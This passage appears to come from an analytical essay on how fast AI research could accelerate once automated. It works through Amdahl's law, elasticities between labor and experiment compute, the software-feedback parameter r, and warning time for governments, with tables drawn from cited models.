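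Applied to research, the strictest version of this argument is Amdahl's law. The cap on the speedup is higher if more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the general formula. If AI does a share α of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people concentrate on the rest, research labor can grow by a factor of at most

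(1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI does | Cap if σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Cap if σ = 0.3 | Cap if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, from the GATE model of AI and growth. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic engineers' code output also suggested an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and other research work. If that holds for research tasks in general, leaving 10% of the work to humans would be a much weaker limit than Amdahl's law implies.

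### Experiment compute as the next bottleneck

Even with plenty of AI labor, research may still be short of experiment compute. Suppose that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that compute stays fixed. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labor:

| Elasticity between labor and compute | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
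| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

The second row is close to an example that Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. In that example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Limited compute would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after progress had sped up enormously.

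Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They examined how compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Two versions of the analysis gave contradictory results. One put the elasticity at 2.58, which would mean labor can easily replace compute. The other put it at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor would achieve nothing without more experiments.

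The answers conflict because the two versions measure research compute in different units. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, but a realistic experiment needs 100 times as much of it because the best models have grown. A company that buys 100 times as much compute can run as many experiments as before, but each costs ten times as much. The company seems to have switched readily to the cheaper input if we count raw compute, but if we count experiments, it has kept buying something that became much more expensive, presumably because employees couldn't replace it.

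The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

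The conflict comes down to whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If they can, more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, and better researchers can choose them more carefully. If every important idea needs a test at nearly full scale, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

### When software progress can sustain itself

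The case for fast change starts with AI researchers improving the software they run on. Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company's compute is fixed. If better software halves the compute each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many. They then make further improvements, but these are harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson describe this balance with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvements adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, so progress accelerates without more compute, while if r is below 1, progress slows down.

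Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model of this process. Let A be software efficiency and E the research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ and r = λ/β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Here are two paths with β set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, which is about the current pace for training efficiency:

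| Software efficiency | Time to reach it if r = 0.7 | Time to reach it if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 8 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 32 times | 36 months | 14 months |
| 512 times | 107 months | 17 months |

The second path is close to the one Chan and colleagues calculate from historical data, in which the pace of progress increases tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. But even the first path reaches an eightfold improvement in under a year and a half, so progress that eventually fades could still be very disruptive.

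Both paths leave out the sudden increase in labor when AI first becomes able to do all the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens to do a day of research work. That would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

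Estimates of r are mostly near or above 1, but very uncertain. Tadepalli compares published figures from different areas of software, including language-model and computer-vision estimates from Ho and Whitfill, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
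| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Several of these figures may be too high for a takeoff with fixed compute. Compute was growing rapidly when researchers collected the data, and some software improvements are useful only in large training runs. Most estimates also measure compute savings in training, although the number of AI researchers increases with savings in running models. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and this omission would make r too low.

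### Can progress accelerate before full automation?

Estimates of r usually assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption. In the model, acceleration can sustain itself only if AI labor becomes efficient quickly enough and the share of tasks that need people shrinks quickly enough. Efficiency gains alone would leave research limited by the tasks that need people, while a shrinking human share alone would spread the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks. If both conditions hold, progress can keep accelerating even though the human share never reaches zero.

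For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth of research staff (about 2.4-fold), both on a logarithmic scale. This gives the 1.07 in the table, barely above the threshold of 1, compared with 3.45 for the human share. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one.

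The figure of 3.45 may make the gap between tasks and research programs look easier to close than it is, because Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. He uses METR's tests to estimate how research work is spread across task lengths, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work people still do. But choosing a research direction may take only an afternoon and still be one of the last tasks AI learns. If so, the human share would shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

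Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over the same period, as staff reported, the productivity gain was about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

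Four times is probably too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the later points were probably worth more than the early ones. For example, if productivity doubled over the last four points, each was worth 19%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

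### A slow stretch, then a jump

The slow and fast cases can both be right at different times. Jones and Tonetti compare three futures that look the same for 75 years, with machines improving at the usual pace in each. In the first, people always have to do 3% of tasks. In the second, the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. In the third, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes.

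AI research could follow a similar pattern over a much shorter period. Suppose research is subject to Amdahl's law, and full automation provides a thousand times as much labor as people did. Labor and fixed experiment compute again matter equally:

| Work left to people | Labor compared with before AI | Pace of research if the labor–compute elasticity is 1 | Pace if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
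| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| None | 1,000 times | 32 times | 2 times |

If AI stalled with 10% of the work left and then learned to do all of it at once, the pace in the third column would jump tenfold. The human tasks would have delayed the takeoff without making it more gradual. In the last column, the same breakthrough would hardly change the pace, because compute would already be limiting research. The gap between automating tasks and automating research programs therefore affects takeoff most when labor can make up for scarce compute.

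A period of acceleration could also end before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. At first, it would look just like the start of a takeoff. For example, suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and the gains would stop until AI could improve the other process.

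### Does partial automation smooth the jump?

If the human share in the last table shrinks steadily instead of getting stuck, the pace rises in stages from 1.4 to 32 times the original. Partial automation also speeds up the research needed for full automation, so the last stages arrive sooner.

Davidson modeled this process in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds. He defined the length of a takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, and he gave roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than a year. In the model, harder tasks require more effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. AI that can do some of the tasks helps increase both.

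Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If partial automation makes each tenfold increase take three quarters as long as the one before, the takeoff lasts 2.7 years. Early speedups make the change smoother but leave less time between the first clear signs and full automation.

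The share of tasks AI can do may also rise too fast for this smoothing to help much. Chan and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from 1% in March. A company can therefore pass 20% in its own research within months. This doesn't mean that Davidson's three years have begun, since his 20% refers to cognitive work across the whole economy.

### Automating research or automating the economy

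Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work throughout the economy, not from automating research. They think deliberate research and development explains only a modest part of past economic growth. They also argue that research requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could already do much of the work in other jobs. If they are right, broad automation should come before or alongside any takeoff in AI research.

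Broad automation could also speed up AI development. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI that does more useful work earns more money, which pays for more chips, and its use at work generates data for further training. These effects add to those of automated research. If the feedback from research had a strength of 0.7 and the feedback through the economy 0.4, the total would be 1.1. Acceleration sustains itself above 1, so the two together could sustain it even though neither could alone.

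This feedback already operates within AI companies. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still provide most of the money they spend. The feedback is much weaker in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

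One reply to Erdil and Barnett is that software can improve much faster than the economy can build data centers. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips and buildings take years. Local opposition may add to the delay, since it stopped at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Another reply is that AI research may not need such broad abilities. Chan and colleagues expect it to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and takes place at the companies that know AI best. Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could then accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, such as optimizing algorithms, without accelerating similarly in the rest of the economy. Mathematics and software might advance very quickly while messier work changes slowly.

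Erdil and Barnett could be right about where most of the value will come from even if automated research determines how soon that value arrives. When applied to the speed of takeoff, their argument depends heavily on whether research can accelerate much without more chips for experiments. If it can't, a takeoff has to wait for the economy to produce those chips. Otherwise, AI research could accelerate long before most other jobs change.

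### How much warning there would be

If r is 1.4 and compute is not a bottleneck, a government that starts writing a law when AI first automates all AI research might have little time to finish it. Software would improve as much in the 17 months of the fast path above as it would in about 40 months at today's pace. Training runs can take three months or more, which might slow this down, but companies can also improve a model between runs. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend preparing emergency plans and ways to pause automated research before the acceleration begins.

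If tasks that need people hold progress back until AI suddenly becomes able to do them, there may be more years to prepare but fewer obvious signs that a takeoff is near. The pace of research could stay at about three times its old level until shortly before it jumped. Developers would learn more from tracking which tasks still need people, and whether AI is starting to do those too, than from tracking the pace of research, but governments might not have this information.

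The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper on measuring automation could help. The more recent paper recommends estimating r with data on how much companies spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI that does research. That breakdown would also help show whether compute or human labor is the tighter limit.

If experiment compute or broad automation sets the pace, outsiders should get more warning, because they can see data centers being built, electricity demand rising and employment changing. But governments would also have to deal with displaced workers earlier, perhaps while AI research still needed people.

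Dangerous AI abilities could arrive quickly even if economic growth were slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that an economy that depends on every link is also easy to damage by breaking one. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system, even if many other tasks still needed people. Defenses can also take longer than attacks. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
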